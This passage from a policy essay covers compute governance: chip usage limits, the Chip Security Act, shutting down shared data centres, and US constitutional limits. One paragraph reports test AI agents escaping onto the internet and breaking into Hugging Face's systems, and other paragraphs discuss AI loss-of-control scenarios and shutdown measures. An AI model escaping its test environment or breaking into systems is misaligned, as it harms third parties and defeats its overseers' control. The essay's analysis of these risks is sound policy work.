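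*Usage limits* give a chip an allowance of computation that runs down as it works. When the allowance is gone, the chip stops until its owner obtains a new licence. Ansari describes three ways to build this:

- Designers could scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to switch off something essential. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up about half of one percent of an H100.
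- A separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case could watch everything going in and out of the chip. It would be easier to protect, but one fault could stop the chip, and nobody has worked out how much it would slow the work.
- Manufacturers could adapt the performance counters that H100s already have. That would be cheapest and least secure, because the counters were built for debugging and owners can reach them through the chip's firmware.

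Ansari cites one estimate that the new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough of them were in use.

*Remote disabling* lets someone other than the owner turn the chip off. A usage limit has nearly the same effect, since a regulator can decline to renew the allowance.

A location check interferes little with a chemist's work, because the chip keeps running whatever the result. A usage limit affects her directly, because weather forecasts and protein simulations use up the allowance just as language models do, and a failure in the licensing system would stop all of them. Exempting science would require the chip to distinguish scientific work from other computation, which a usage counter cannot do.

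### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill on this subject, the Chip Security Act, would require something much closer to a location check. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (press release, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Under the committee's text, quoted at length in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. Commerce could choose among several kinds, including location checks by timed messages and periodic visits by auditors.

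Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Commerce would also study stronger mechanisms and could require them, perhaps four years after the bill became law. Rehman, who wants faster action, complains that regularly scheduled audits give smugglers time to move the evidence.

By early December 2026 the bill's supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had just endorsed a group of chip measures for that bill, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text would place new duties on businesses to track their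 chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. It cites a former White House official as saying the text would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Congress had not yet passed any of these measures.

#### NVIDIA's objection and the supporters' reply

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues against built-in controls on the grounds that a hidden control endangers every buyer. The company's GPUs are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems, city traffic controls and television studios, and anyone who stole the means to disable the chips could shut down any of these. NVIDIA compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. According to Taipei Times (2025), NVIDIA issued the post in English and Chinese, a week after China had summoned the company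 over American proposals to track exported chips.

It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government arranged access to the keys so investigators could read encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the government eventually abandoned it.

Supporters of the bill say NVIDIA is attacking something they have not proposed. A campaign group's fact sheet, *The Chip Security Act*, describes a location check that a software update could install, run by companies instead of the government. The check would not see what the chip computes or slow the chip down. Data centres with no internet connection could use on-site audits or certificates from an American company that controls the chips. The bill says that nothing in it requires a mechanism that would hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

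The bill's supporters overstate their case when they say it forbids kill switches. The clause they quote stops officials from reading the bill as requiring one, but manufacturers could build one anyway. Still, the bill addresses most of NVIDIA's fears about hospitals, because its requirement covers only advanced chips abroad and would not apply to an American hospital's machines or a game console.

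NVIDIA has also weakened its own case on feasibility. It has confirmed that it built optional software for customers to indicate which country a chip is in, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account.

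The remaining dispute is over who controls the software. NVIDIA accepts features that the user controls, but a smuggler is also a user and would switch them off. The bill addresses this through its reporting duty, under which a chip that stops responding prompts a report to BIS. An honest owner's chip would also stop responding if the network failed. The bill calls for a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before a report is due, so much of the burden on foreign universities and hospitals depends on how long Commerce allows.

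Tracking chips could reduce the burden of export controls on people who build no frontier AI. The fact sheet argues that officials who can tell where chips are have less reason to block sales to whole regions where smugglers operate. A Brazilian university that now needs a licence for eight H100s might then need only a location check, but only if the Commerce Department relaxed its licence requirements in return.

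### Switching off a shared data centre

Someone who wants to stop a dangerous AI system could close one customer's account, disconnect some servers, cut power to a building or disconnect a whole region. The narrower steps spare other customers, but they work only if the operator knows where the system is running.

A cloud company often runs many customers' programs on the same servers, and even customers with their own servers share the building's power, cooling and network. Cutting the power to stop one customer's AI system could therefore also stop a hospital's records, a bank's payments and a city's benefits office. Amazon's cloud fault of October 2025 gives some idea of the damage, but engineers were trying to repair that accidental fault as fast as they could, whereas a deliberate shutdown might have to last until investigators were sure the AI system was gone.

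*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* argues that governments may need this power and must first be able to find the hardware. In its optimistic case, the system has reached only a few data centres that officials can easily locate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says an off switch works only if people notice the danger in time, can trace it to machines they can reach, and can stop those machines without creating a greater hazard. The last condition is the hardest to meet in a shared building.

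The tracing can be slow. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test found a way onto the internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. Hugging Face could defend itself without shutting down anybody else. If the agents could have done more damage in those four days, officials might have wanted to cut off far more machines than necessary.

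People who build no frontier AI may still depend on the AI system itself. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that once AI runs parts of power grids, communications or the financial system, shutting it down could do enormous harm. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down fully and to consider whether using it would disrupt critical infrastructure. Spare machines elsewhere can protect a hospital whose computers merely share a building with an AI company's, but they don't help if the hospital relies on the model that officials switch off.

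Studies of the worst emergencies look at infrastructure because an AI system cannot run without it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes targeting the infrastructure the system needs to survive, and would accept the system's continued existence if it could no longer operate freely. In an assessment for RAND, Vermeer examined more drastic measures and found serious limits to each. Shutting down the internet faces "formidable technical and logistical barriers". A high-altitude nuclear explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics, but it might not disable shielded machines. It would also wreck civilian infrastructure and could start a nuclear war.

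RAND has also run exercises in which participants responded to a fictional AI emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted a detailed response plan and tougher critical infrastructure in place before the crisis began. Existing law offers little guidance for such a plan. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found that only seven contained binding requirements to be able to stop an AI system. None fully explained how to coordinate a shutdown, what to keep running or when to restart.

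The simplest way to protect bystanders is to keep frontier AI in separate buildings. A training cluster that serves one developer can lose power without interrupting a bank's computer systems. Separation would be much harder for finished models, which companies run in many ordinary data centres to be near their customers. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop AI agents at each point where they could be halted, and emergency authority to order a stop at the infrastructure level. The better operators can stop one customer without affecting others, the less often officials would need that authority.

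### Constitutional limits in the United States

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, but it gives cloud customers limited protection against identity checks. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) the Supreme Court upheld a law that makes banks keep records on customers and report large cash transactions. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, it held that a customer has no Fourth Amendment claim over the bank's own records. A cloud provider's count of the chip-hours a customer uses looks very similar to those bank records.

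Detailed monitoring is harder to defend in court. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required the government to get a warrant for a phone company's records of where a customer had been, because they revealed so much about the person's life. A continuous log of someone's computing might support a similar argument. Cloud companies also have rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. A compute law could meet that requirement by giving companies a short period to appeal before complying.

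Courts have not settled whether the government can make a company help it get into a customer's device. In 2016 the FBI demanded Apple's help with a suspected terrorist's phone but, according to Bernabei and colleagues, had someone else break into it before a court heard the dispute. A law that required monitoring software on chips could raise the question again.

The First Amendment matters most for rules on code and research. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech. Another court agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), but upheld a ban on publishing a program that unlocked DVDs because the ban was aimed at what the program did. A limit on cluster size would probably survive a First Amendment challenge because it regulates what a machine does. MIRI's draft treaty would also need a ban on publishing more efficient training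 methods to keep its thresholds current, and that ban would be much harder to defend.

Reporting requirements can also raise free speech questions. In 2024 an appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies explain how they defined hate speech. A requirement to report the number of computing operations used would be much easier to defend, because that number is a plain fact. Making companies explain in writing how dangerous a model might be would be closer to the California case.

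Agencies also need authority from Congress. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has expected clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a question of vast economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A national licensing system for data centres would almost certainly need a new statute. Export controls are harder to challenge in court because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the usual requirements for public comment and court review of agency decisions, though companies can still bring constitutional claims. Perez notes that in the June 2026 case the government neither published its order to Anthropic nor stated its legal basis.

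These limits do little to protect people burdened by export controls. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. A university in Brazil therefore has no constitutional claim over the chips it cannot buy, although a drug company in Ohio could challenge a search of its cloud records. Right-to-compute laws cannot help the university either, because they bind only state and local governments.

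### How widely each control spreads its costs

| Control | Who else bears the cost | What it costs them | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down a shared data centre or region | Every tenant and the public they serve | Loss of essential services | Accidental outages only |
| Identity checks on all cloud accounts | Nearly every cloud customer | Personal details and some paperwork | Forecasts; the rule never took effect |
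| Usage limits inside chips | Every owner of a covered chip | Licence renewals, and stoppages if the system fails | Forecasts; still needs research |
| Export licences for chips | Foreign buyers, even of a few chips | Delay, refusal and cautious sellers | Measured for suppliers, but not for scientists |
| Location checks | Foreign owners of advanced chips | Disclosure of a rough location, and reports to BIS when a chip doesn't answer | Prototypes exist |
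| Chip-hour reports above a high threshold | A few very large customers | Disclosure of identity and total use | Providers already have the records |
| Duties on frontier developers | Almost nobody, unless the government blocks a model | Loss of access to the model | The June 2026 withdrawal |

An identity check would affect the most people but inconvenience most of them very little. A shutdown could kill people, though it might never happen. Among the controls governments use now, export licences probably burden outsiders most, because they apply to even a single chip and can prevent a purchase. Reporting requirements that start at a high threshold and duties on developers burden outsiders least.

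Much of the difference depends on how companies treat customers when they are unsure whether a control covers them. With a chip-hour threshold, the provider checks each customer's total use and leaves small customers alone. Under an export licence requirement, a seller who is unsure has good reason to refuse. In June 2026 Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it could be certain of obeying an order to exclude them only by blocking every user. An order limited to accounts above a certain level of use would have left most of those users alone, but it would also have let some foreign nationals keep their access.
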